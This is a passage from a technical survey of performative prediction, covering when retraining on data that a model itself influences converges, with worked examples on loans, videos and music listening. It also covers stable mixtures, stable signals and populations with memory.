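In the coin example, the first two models are 0 and 0.3. Switching from the first to the second changes 3% of the outcomes, which changes the slope of the loss by 0.06. The loss has a curvature of 2, so the best fit moves by 0.06/2 = 0.03, from 0.3 to 0.33.

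The Banach fixed-point theorem completes the proof. It applies to any map that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1. Such a map cannot have two fixed points, because applying it would bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. Applying the map repeatedly converges, because each step is at most ρ times as long as the previous one, so the total length of the steps is finite.

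The same sum gives a stopping rule. If the last round of retraining moved the model by c, the stable model is at most ρc/(1 − ρ) away. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, practitioners stop once the updates fall below some threshold. After a last update of 0.01, the stable model is at most about 0.0011 away when ρ is 0.1, but it could be 0.09 away when ρ is 0.9. Small updates are therefore weak evidence of convergence unless the bank has some idea of ρ.

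Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no better general rate exists for retraining on the latest data alone. They also proved that, under Perdomo and colleagues' assumptions, no method of pooling data from several earlier rounds can guarantee a rate better than (ρ/2)ᵗ.

Whether pooling helps depends on the direction of the feedback. In the coin example, feedback pushes the model steadily upwards, so including old data slows it down, and pooling the first two rounds equally gives 0.315 instead of 0.33. If successive models instead overshoot in alternating directions, averaging dampens the swings. With a feedback of −0.9, for instance, the error shrinks by about a third per round when two rounds are pooled, but by only a tenth without pooling.

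Using data from a source that does not respond to the model helps more reliably. Lee and Zrnic show that if a fraction α of the training data comes from such a source, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ. A bank with ρ = 1.4 could lower the factor to 0.7 by taking half its records from such a source. However, the resulting model is the best fit to the mixture, not to the bank's own borrowers.

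### Two ways for retraining to fail

The first counterexample uses a loss with no curvature. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, which is linear in θ when y is fixed. If the deployed θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the loss increases with θ, so the best response is θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative and the loss decreases with θ, so the best response is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable.

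In ordinary supervised learning, a lack of strong convexity usually just slows training. Here, a tiny change in the slope of the loss can move the model from one end of its range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty to such a loss. If the penalty is (γ/2)θ², the next model is −ρθ. For β = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, retraining from 1 gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on towards 0. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, but in most problems it also changes which model is stable.

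The other counterexample is the earlier example in which the outcome flips from 1 to 0 when θ reaches ½, so no stable model exists. Its loss, squared error, has plenty of curvature, but its distribution map changes too abruptly for any finite ε to describe. The models 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 and their outcomes differ by 1, a ratio of 500. The ratio grows without bound as the two models approach ½ from opposite sides.

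Sharp responses of this kind may be common. When people act on a cut-off, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level, the distribution map jumps if many patients have nearly the same score. If 3,000 of 10,000 patients score just below the cut-off, raising every score by 0.001 changes the treatment of all 3,000. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, argue that the map jumps whenever people act on a cut-off, which is too strong as a general claim. If the 10,000 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same increase takes only about 10 more patients over the cut-off, so the population's data change gradually.

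A policy trained on a reward model can respond just as sharply. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time if the usual penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 1, and 99.995% of the time if the weight is 0.01. In the second case, reversing the difference in score almost completely reverses the policy. A weak penalty therefore brings iterated RLHF closer to the flipping example, because a small change in the reward model can then replace nearly all the answers that people compare.

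Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can oscillate when the loss has a kink, and can fail when ρ is 1 or more.

### Gradient steps and finite samples

Full retraining finds the exact minimum after every deployment. Repeated gradient descent takes a single step downhill instead:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η·E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

η is the step size. The slope is calculated from the current data and leaves out how the data would change in response to a new model, so the procedure leads to the stable model rather than the optimal one.

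Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence of gradient descent only for ε below γ/(β + γ), even with very small steps, and asked whether it also converges for ε between this limit and γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that, with a suitable step size, it converges whenever ρ is below 1.

It reduces computing time but not the number of deployments. With η = 0.25, the coin forecaster who starts at 0 moves to 0.15, then 0.233, 0.278 and 0.303. The distance from the stable model shrinks by 45% per deployment, compared with 90% under full retraining.

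Both procedures so far assume that the learner knows the whole distribution D(θ), while a bank has only a sample of borrowers. Perdomo and colleagues extended their theorem to samples, but at a high price. To stay within Δ of the stable model, their guarantee needs on the order of

(1/(εΔ))ᵐ

cases per round, where m is the number of dimensions in the data. It also requires ρ to be below ½, because sampling error may shift the data as much as the model does. With ε = Δ = 0.1, this is 10,000 cases for the coin, which has one feature and one outcome. For loan records with ten features and one outcome it is 10²², ignoring constants.

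The sample size requirement comes from the method of proof. The proof works only if the sample matches the entire distribution in earth mover's distance, which is far more than fitting a model requires. Under the formula, the required sample size even grows as ε falls, although weaker feedback should make the problem easier.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on dimension by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model from one case at a time. In their "greedy" version, the learner deploys the new model after every update. If ρ is below 1 and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, then after k updates

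E‖θ_{k+1} − θ_PS‖² ≤ M / (γ²(1 − ρ)²k + 8L²).

The constants M and L depend on how noisy the slopes from single cases are, and M also depends on the starting distance. The squared distance falls in proportion to 1/k, or 1/T after T updates, as in ordinary learning from a fixed distribution, so halving the distance takes about four times as many cases. Feedback in effect reduces the curvature from γ to γ(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9, guaranteeing the same distance takes about 100 times as many cases as it would without feedback.

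Learners who cannot deploy that often can use the "lazy" version, which collects a number of cases proportional to kᵅ after the kth deployment, for some chosen α. To bring the expected squared distance down to 0.0001, the greedy version needs on the order of 10,000 cases and 10,000 deployments. With α = 2, the lazy version needs about 100 deployments and a million cases, again ignoring constants.

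In simulations with a single number to estimate, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. This fits the theory, in which strong feedback does not slow the lazy learner's progress towards the best fit because its data comes from a fixed distribution between deployments.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, explain why methods designed for fixed data work here. If a learner could sample from D(θ_PS), the data that the stable model would induce, finding that model would be an ordinary learning problem. A real learner samples from D(θ), which biases the gradient by at most εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖. This bias shrinks as θ approaches θ_PS, and when ρ is below 1 it is too small to cancel the pull of the curvature toward θ_PS. The same argument covers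 a family of standard algorithms. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao also modified these algorithms so that the number of deployments grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, without needing many more samples.

A bank that retrains on samples may also want to know how uncertain its estimate of the stable model is. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for estimating this uncertainty, including ways to combine a few reliable outcome labels with many unlabelled cases.

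### Neural networks

The theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes its parameters but not its predictions, so the loss usually has several equally good minima. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe results for smooth losses that need not be convex, but these guarantee only an approximately stationary model, where the average slope of the loss on the model's own data is close to zero. Such a model may not fit those data best.

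Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by measuring everything in predictions. Borrowers respond to the risk scores they receive and not to the weights inside the network. Squared error is also strongly convex in the prediction, whatever produced that prediction. The distance between two models f and f′ is now the average squared difference between their predictions,

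‖f − f′‖² = E[(f(x) − f′(x))²],

taken over the population before any deployment. The new sensitivity condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε_χ‖f − f′‖²,

where χ² is the Pearson divergence. For each kind of case, it takes the squared change in frequency, divides by the frequency under f, and adds up the results. If a group grows from 10% to 12% of all cases and the rest shrink to match, the divergence is 0.02²/0.1 + 0.02²/0.9, or about 0.0044.

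Let γ now be the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M the largest slope of the loss in the prediction, and C a limit on how much rarer any kind of case can become after deployment. If the set of available prediction functions is convex, retraining shrinks distances by a factor of at least

√(C·ε_χ)·M/γ,

and it converges to a unique set of predictions when this ratio is below 1. Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set, because the average of two networks may need a larger network to represent it. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result with squared error. If the networks can approximate the ideal predictions to within κ, and twice the ratio is below 1, retraining ends up within a distance proportional to κ of the ideal stable predictions.

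The gain requires a stricter condition on how people respond to the model. The χ² divergence is infinite if one model leads to cases that never occur under another, so the condition allows deployment to change how common each kind of case is, but not to create new kinds. If every applicant in a finite set of records raised a reported figure by a tiny amount, the earth mover's distance would be tiny, but the χ² divergence could be infinite. Mofakhami and colleagues show that if the earth mover's distance replaces the χ² divergence in the condition, retraining can alternate between two models forever, even at very low sensitivity.

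"Performative Prediction with Neural Networks" tests the theory on a public set of credit records with 11 features per applicant, using a network with six hidden units. It simulates applicants' responses with a rule called "resample if rejected". The bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk, scaled to between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant replaces easily manipulated features, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant drawn at random. For this rule the ratio is (1 − δ)/δ, so the result for networks applies when δ is above about 0.67.

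Mofakhami and colleagues ran the simulation with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts, and also converged with networks of 8, 16 and 32 hidden units. The theory does not cover the two lower values, where the model has more influence and convergence is harder. Mofakhami and colleagues expect a stable network to rely less on the features applicants can manipulate, because random swaps break the link between those features and default.

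The experiment shows that retraining a network can converge, but only under very weak feedback, when most of the resampling would happen whatever the network predicted. At δ = 0.7, the bank rejects even the safest-looking applicant 70% of the time, and at δ = 0.9 the network can vary the chance of rejection only between 90% and 100%.

Khorsandi and colleagues later relaxed the conditions somewhat. They removed C from the ratio for convex sets of predictors by measuring distances on the data that the deployed model induces. They also proved that averaging the data from the last two rounds raises the limit on the ratio from 1 to about 1.155 when C is close to 1. In their simulation with the same credit records and response rule, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused, especially in the early rounds. Longer histories helped further,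 but with diminishing gains.

Measuring sensitivity in predictions leaves out the step from prediction to decision. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that people often respond to a decision based on the prediction, such as a refusal, but they leave that case open. Two networks with almost identical predictions can lead to different decisions about an applicant close to the cut-off.

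## Repeated retraining when the model's influence is strong

When a bank's influence ratio ρ is 1 or more, retraining is not guaranteed to settle on a stable model. A stable model may well exist, because its existence does not require ρ to be below 1, and a better procedure might find it. However, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that there is probably no fast procedure for finding a stable model in the general case, even when ρ is only slightly above 1. Other work from 2026 avoids this difficulty, either by letting the learner choose at random among several models or by assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

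### The barrier just above ρ = 1

At ρ = 1 exactly, a stable model is still easy to find, although plain retraining can miss it. In the earlier example where retraining turns θ into −ρθ, a learner who starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Halpern iteration, a method from 1967, mixes each refitted model with the starting one, giving the starting model a weight of ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on. This gives the sequence 1, 0, ⅓, 0, ⅕, 0 and so on, which approaches the stable model at 0. Call a model stable to within Δ if, on the data it induces, no other model's loss is lower by more than Δ. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that at ρ = 1, Halpern iteration finds such a model in a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ.

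Above 1, the problem becomes PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. The standard picture is a large network of one-way paths in which every junction has at most one way in and one way out. A walker at the start of a path knows that the path must end, but reaching the end may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. One of those problems is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player in a game can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in general games, and most researchers doubt one exists.

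The proof disguises a hard fixed-point problem as a retraining problem. Suppose T is some complicated map whose fixed point is hard to find. Now imagine a population for which the best fit to the data from θ is

G(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

A model is stable for this population exactly when T(θ) = θ, so finding a stable model solves the original problem. When λ is small, retraining barely moves the model, so ρ stays close to 1. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most 5 and λ is 0.01, then ρ is at most 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04. But a smaller λ requires the learner to find a stable model more precisely. With λ at 0.01, the learner must find a model within 0.001 of its own refit to bring T(θ) within 0.1 of θ.

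The threshold above 1 at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the tolerance, Δ. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness when ρ can be as large as 1 + Δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for Δ = 0.001. They also cite an algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas that runs in reasonable time as long as ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times Δ. The threshold's distance from 1 is thus known up to a constant factor. The hard cases use squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an unusual loss or a sudden jump in behaviour. A further result, which doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, shows that any method that learns only by deploying a model and refitting it needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

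These are worst-case results about populations constructed to encode a puzzle, and real borrowers may be much easier to deal with. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable models are hard to find in standard strategic classification, and suspect they may be easier to find there. A bank with ρ = 1.5 might find a stable model without trouble, but it has no general method to rely on.

### Stable mixtures

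Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the barrier by asking for less. Their learner may hold several models and draw one at random for each deployment. A mixture μ over models is stable to within Δ if, for every fixed model θ′,

E[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ E[Risk(θ′, D(θ))] + Δ, with θ drawn from μ.

The left-hand side is the average loss of the mixture, with each model evaluated on the data it induces. The right-hand side is the loss of one fixed model on all those data pooled together. If the inequality holds with a small Δ, no single model would have done noticeably better on those pooled data.

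The flipping example, in which the outcome is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, has no stable model, but mixtures of models can come arbitrarily close to stability. In an even mix of 0.499 and 0.501, the lower value produces an outcome of 1 and the higher value an outcome of 0, so each has a loss of 0.501², or about 0.251. The pooled data are half ones and half zeros, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.001. Moving the two values closer to ½ shrinks this gap, though it never reaches zero.

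Randomizing is not enough by itself. An even mix of 0 and 1, the two models that ordinary retraining alternates between, also produces half ones and half zeros, but each of its predictions is wrong by the maximum amount. Its loss is therefore 1, compared with 0.25 for a fixed prediction of 0.5.

### Why no assumption about people is needed

Stable mixtures come from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner picks a model in each round and only then sees the case that the model has to predict. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

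Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ),

the total loss it suffered minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than T, whatever the cases are, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Many standard procedures qualify when the loss is convex, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes.

Farina and Perdomo proved that if a learner runs any such algorithm (without randomness of its own) and then mixes evenly over the T models it deployed, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the sampled cases. They compare the mixture with a fixed alternative θ′. In round t, the learner draws a fresh case from D(θ_t), so the difference between the losses of θ_t and θ′ on that case equals, on average, the difference between their expected losses on D(θ_t). The differences on the drawn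 cases add up to at most the regret.

The proof never uses the distribution map. No-regret algorithms work even against an opponent who sees the current model and then picks the worst case for it. A population that reacts to the model, however strongly or abruptly, can't be harder to handle than that opponent. The result therefore holds even when ρ is large or, as in the flipping example, undefined.

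How fast the mixture stabilizes depends on the loss. For a convex loss, gradient descent reduces Δ to 1.5·GD/√T, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and D is the largest distance between two permitted models. If the loss is also strongly convex with constant γ, the guarantee improves to G²(1 + log T)/(2γT), which is close to the 1/T rate that earlier work established only for ρ below 1. Squared loss and logistic loss in linear models are usually not strongly convex in the parameters for individual cases, but a more elaborate algorithm still achieves a rate of about d·log(T)/T for d parameters.

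The same argument applies to several learners who affect each other's data. Earlier guarantees for n banks required the square root of ρ₁² + … + ρₙ² to be below 1. Thirty banks with a ratio of 0.2 each do not meet this condition, since the root is about 1.1. If every bank runs a no-regret algorithm, the joint record of their models is a stable mixture for each of them, however many banks there are. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends mixed notions of stability to reinforcement learning and proves that, under one restricted form of feedback, the gap to global stability cannot fall below a certain level.

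The theorem does require convexity. In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the outcome z always equals θ and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so a model's loss falls as it gets farther from the outcome. For every mixture over models between 0 and 1, some fixed model then has an average loss at least ¼ lower on the outcomes the mixture produces. Neural networks have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem does not directly cover them either.

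As an example of using a mixture, Farina and Perdomo describe a school system that draws a model at random to predict which students will graduate and offers help to those whose predictions fall below a cut-off. They assume that each student responds to their own prediction, not to the lottery over models. If people respond to the lottery itself, the mixture no longer produces the data that the definition assumes. Two people with identical records could also get different predictions, which a school or a bank may find hard to defend.

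### Fitting to all past data

Follow-the-leader, the oldest no-regret algorithm in online learning, is close to ordinary retraining, except that in each round the learner fits a model to all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. For a strongly convex loss, its regret grows only logarithmically.

In the flipping example, the best fit to all past outcomes is their average. A learner who starts at 0 sees an outcome of 1 and moves to 1, as in ordinary retraining. The next outcome is 0. Ordinary retraining would return to 0, but this learner moves to ½, the average of 1 and 0. The following models are ⅓, ½, 0.4, ½, 0.429 and so on, approaching ½ from below.

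Fitting only to the last round makes the model oscillate because one batch of outcomes determines all of it. When the learner keeps all the data, the hundredth outcome can move the average by at most 0.01. The model can no longer jump across the range, and whenever it takes a small step over the threshold, the resulting outcome moves it back. After 100 rounds, an even mix of all the deployed models has an average loss of 0.275. The best fixed model has a loss of 0.25 on the same data, so the mix is stable to within about 0.025, even though it includes the two poor models from the start.

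The guarantee applies to the mixture. Pooling does not make the latest model stable, because this problem has no stable model. Many firms retrain on accumulated data, which may partly explain why their models do not swing wildly, but they deploy only the newest model.

### Fewer deployments, and a return to one model

No-regret algorithms can work with a single case per deployment, but they need many deployments. For a convex loss with G and D both equal to 1, gradient descent needs 22,500 deployments to guarantee a tolerance of 0.01. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to launch a new model only a few dozen times a year.

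Their September 2026 method needs about d·log(1/Δ) deployments, up to logarithmic factors, and still makes no assumption about how people respond. For d = 10 parameters and a tolerance of Δ = 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants. The learner deploys a model near the middle of the range of candidates and uses a batch of cases to estimate the direction in which the loss on those data falls. It then discards the candidates on the other side and repeats. There may be no single answer for the shrinking range to close in on, as there would be in an ordinary search, so the learner keeps a record of every model it deploys. At the end it computes weights for mixing them, which takes no further deployments.

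With one parameter, this means repeatedly halving the range of candidate models. In the flipping example, the learner deploys 0.5, observes an outcome of 0 and discards everything above 0.5. It then deploys 0.25, observes a 1 and discards everything below 0.25, and continues with 0.375 and 0.4375. The tenth model is 0.499. An even mix of that model and 0.5 is stable to within 0.0005, about fifty times closer than the pooled fit came in 100 rounds.

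Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when the tolerance is small compared with 1/d, no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer deployments than a constant times the smaller of 1/Δ² and d·log(1/Δ). The dependence on d matters for large models. With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the halving method would need millions of deployments. Gradient descent, whose count does not grow with d if G and D stay fixed, would need fewer.

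When ρ is at most 1, the learner can replace the mixture with one model. The halving method can produce mixtures that meet a slightly stronger condition than stability. Let S(θ) be the average slope of the loss at θ on the data that θ induces. The condition is

E[S(θ)·(θ − θ′)] ≤ Δ for every θ′, with θ drawn from μ.

Let θ̄ be the mean of the models in such a mixture. Its loss on its own data exceeds the lowest possible loss on those data by at most

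Δ + ½(εβ − γ)·V,

where V is never negative and grows as the models in the mixture spread out. If ρ = εβ/γ is at most 1, the second term is zero or negative, so θ̄ is itself stable to within Δ. The curvature of the loss then outweighs the change in the data between the separate models and their mean.

This works even at ρ = 1, where retraining can oscillate forever, and it also helps just below 1. At ρ = 0.999, under the general bound, retraining may take about 6,900 rounds to cut the distance from the stable model by a factor of 1,000, whereas the number of deployments in the new method does not depend on ρ. Above the threshold, averaging can fail. In the flipping example, the mean of 0.499 and 0.501 is 0.5, which produces only zeros, so its loss is 0.25 on data that a prediction of 0 would fit perfectly.

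### Stable signals

A stable mixture may be stable without anyone knowing what it has learned. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes a specific assumption about how people respond and gets a specific answer in return. Suppose that when a platform deploys the prediction h, cases with features x have an average outcome of

αf*(x) + βh(x).

The function f* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and α > 0 is its strength. The number β is the strength of the feedback and is unrelated to the smoothness constant also written β. In Hardt's example, the outcome is the time visitors spend watching a video. The signal might be the video's quality, and the prediction affects watch time because the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch.

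The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty δ on large predictions, minimizing the average of (f(x) − y)² + δf(x)². It can do this separately for each x. If m is the average outcome at x, the best prediction a solves 2(a − m) + 2δa = 0, so a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the assumed average gives the update

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

Setting f_{t+1} = f_t gives the fixed point

f_δ = αf*/(1 + δ − β).

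Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the gap by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, which lowers the influence ratio from β to β/(1 + δ), and the contraction theorem for weak influence applies again once the penalty is large enough.

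In this example, α = 1 and β = 3, so the prediction counts three times as much as quality. Outcomes are minutes of viewing above or below the average. For a video with f* = 1, the platform starts with a prediction of 0.

| Round | Prediction with no penalty | Prediction with δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.242 |
| Fixed point | −0.5 | 0.25 |

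Without a penalty, each round triples the distance from the fixed point. With δ = 6, each round multiplies the distance by 3/7, and the predictions converge to 0.25·f*.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty to force convergence can destroy the equilibria the learner was looking for. In Hardt's model, the penalty changes only the scale and sign of the equilibria. The limit of retraining is proportional to f*, so it ranks videos by quality but forecasts watch time poorly. If the platform predicts that a video will be watched for 0.25 minutes more than average, viewers watch it for 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 minutes more than average, seven times the predicted difference.

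A platform that needs only a ranking can drop the penalty and instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions then converges to that of f* for any positive feedback, unless they start exactly opposite to it. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most β/(α + β), which is ¾ in the example. Predictions that start at a right angle to f* are within about 6.5 degrees of it after ten rounds.

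### Measuring the feedback from three models

The update also makes it possible to measure β. Subtracting one round's update from the next gives

f_{t+2} − f_{t+1} = (β/(1 + δ))·(f_{t+1} − f_t).

The platform knows all three models and the penalty, so β is the only unknown. In the example with δ = 6, the first three predictions are 0, 0.1429 and 0.2041. The second change, 0.0612, is 0.4286 times the first, 0.1429. Multiplying this ratio by 7 gives β = 3. The update then gives the stable part, αf* = 7 × 0.1429 − 3 × 0 = 1.

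This works even when retraining does not converge. Without a penalty, the predictions 0, 1 and 4 change by 1 and then by 3, and the ratio of these changes again gives β = 3. The platform needs to deploy only the first two models, because it fits the third to data from the second. Two deployments also revealed the feedback in the coin example. Both calculations assume that nothing else changed between deployments.

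### How far the assumptions hold

The additive form is the strongest assumption. It rules out abrupt responses such as the flipping example, where no fixed multiple of the prediction describes the outcome. It is less restrictive for yes-or-no outcomes, because Hardt proves that the same update holds for logistic loss if the signal and the feedback add in the log-odds. The observed probabilities can then follow an S-shaped curve. But the loss has to match the shape of the response, and a platform may not know that shape.

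The stable signal, f*, is whatever does not depend on the model, so it is not necessarily good. If viewers reliably click on misleading titles, those clicks are part of f*, and retraining will preserve them.

A response that changes over time disrupts convergence less than it disrupts the measurement of β. The influence of the starting model still dies away as long as the size of the feedback always stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, although the predictions may keep moving with the environment. But the three-model calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose the model has no influence and changing tastes alone raise average viewing from 1 to 2 to 4 minutes. Unpenalized retraining then produces the predictions 1, 2 and 4. The changes are 1 and 2, so the calculation gives β = 2 when the true value is 0.

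Feedback may also differ from one input to another. Write s(x) for the stable part and β(x) for the feedback at x. The fixed point becomes

s(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)),

and this can reverse a ranking. Let video A have a stable part of 1 and no feedback, and let video B have a stable part of 0.8 and feedback of 3. With δ = 6, the limits are 1/7 = 0.143 for A and 0.8/4 = 0.2 for B, so the weaker video wins because promotion helps it more. A heavier penalty corrects this: with δ = 60, the limits are 0.0164 and 0.0138, and A is ahead again. The price is that all predictions shrink towards zero, where sampling noise can easily hide the differences between them. In principle, the platform can apply the three-model calculation to each kind of video separately, but it then has much less data for each estimate.

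Finally, Hardt lets deployment change how common each kind of case is, provided that every kind keeps appearing. A platform that stops showing a video gets no more viewing data about it, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on the accepted cases can misdirect the procedure and undermine the convergence guarantee. A mixture theorem that allows any distribution map still applies to the accepted cases, but it then does not cover the applicants the bank rejected.

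Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of human text and their predecessors' output, with the human text as the stable signal. If 10% of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap to the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new data in the same proportions, the gap eventually falls only as t^(−0.1), so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Keeping old data slows the correction here, although it prevented an oscillation in the flipping example.

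### Stable mixtures and stable signals compared

The two approaches can behave very differently, as the video example shows. Suppose predictions must lie between −10 and 10 minutes, and the platform fits to all past data without a penalty. Its predictions for the video with f* = 1 climb from 0 to 10 within six rounds and stay there. Its predictions for a video with f* = 0.5 reach 10 a few rounds later. The mixture of all the models becomes stable, as Farina and Perdomo guarantee, because no permitted prediction fits the resulting data better. But the mixture no longer reflects the difference in quality between the two videos. With a penalty of 6, retraining preserves that difference, with predictions of 0.25 and 0.125, but both are far too low.

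Neither result is optimal. If the noise in viewing times is fixed, the platform can change only the (f* + 3h − h)² part of the squared error. For the first video, this is 441 at the ceiling and 2.25 at the penalized limit. It is zero at h = −0.5, which is both the optimal prediction and the fixed point that unpenalized retraining moves away from. The most accurate model in this example therefore ranks the videos in reverse order of quality. It predicts that a good video will do worse than average and ranks it low, which makes the prediction correct.

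Stability and optimality sometimes coincide. In the flipping example, fitting to all past data produces a mixture that concentrates around ½, which is also the optimal model. Farina and Perdomo consider it an open question which conditions on people's responses would make this happen more generally.

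## People who adapt slowly and populations that drift anyway

A distribution map assumes that the population depends only on the currently deployed model, but people carry their habits over from one model to the next. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music service whose recommended playlists shape what people listen to later. What a listener plays this week depends on years of earlier playlists as well as the latest one. Loan applicants start from finances they arranged to suit the bank's previous model, and some hear about a new model sooner than others. Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. When a bank retrains on last quarter's borrowers, it fits all of these effects at once.

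### A population with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

Here d_{t−1} is the distribution of data in the previous round, θ_t is the model deployed now, and d_t is the distribution that results. The map is fixed but unknown to the learner. A distribution is settled for a model θ if deploying θ again leaves the distribution unchanged.

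Stability now applies to a pair, a distribution d and a model θ. The pair is stable if d is settled for θ and no other model has a lower loss on d. The first condition is new, and it is needed because a model may fit the present data perfectly while people are still adjusting to it, in which case it will soon fit less well.

In an invented example, a music service forecasts how many hours a week its customers will listen and promotes music to them accordingly. If the service kept a forecast of θ in place indefinitely, listening would settle at

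L(θ) = 4 + 0.5θ.

In each round, listening moves halfway from its current level to L(θ). The stable forecast is 8, since L(8) = 8. The service starts with a forecast of 0 and listening settled at 4 hours, and it retrains after every round.

| Round | Deployed forecast | Listening observed | Level at which listening would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
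| 3 | 5.75 | 6.31 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 6.31 | 6.73 | 7.16 |

In round 1, the service records 5 hours of listening and retrains as if this were people's full response to a forecast of 4. But people are only halfway through adjusting, and would have reached 6 hours if the forecast had stayed at 4.

This mistake does little harm to the forecast, which still approaches 8, with the gap shrinking by a quarter each round. It does more harm to any estimate of the service's influence on listening. Raising the forecast from 0 to 4 raised listening from 4 to 5, so each forecast hour seems to add 0.25 hours, when the settled effect is 0.5. If the service used this estimate to calculate the stable forecast, it would get 4/(1 − 0.25) = 5.33 instead of 8. One round later, the estimate is too high. The forecast rises by 1 and listening by 0.75, but part of that increase in listening is a delayed response to the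 earlier rise in the forecast.

### When waiting helps

If the service keeps each forecast for three rounds before retraining, each retraining shrinks the gap to the stable forecast by 44% instead of 25%. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its original size then takes about four retrainings over 12 rounds, compared with eight retrainings over eight rounds for a service that retrains every round.

Waiting therefore requires fewer retrainings but takes longer. It makes sense if launching a model is expensive or if the goal is to learn how strongly the service influences people.

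Waiting can also make retraining fail. Suppose high forecasts lead the service to show more advertising, so that listening settles at 20 − 1.5θ. The stable forecast is again 8. If the service starts at 7 and always waits for the full response, its next forecasts are 9.5, 5.75 and 11.4, each farther from 8 than the last. If it retrains every round instead, the forecasts are 8.25, 7.94 and 8.02. Slow adaptation dampens the swings, much as pooling old data does, but waiting removes that damping.

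Brown and colleagues prove a general convergence result for retraining every round. They use a single number ε to limit how far the new distribution can move per unit of change in either the model or the previous distribution. Retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss, as before. Without memory, εβ/γ < 1 was enough.

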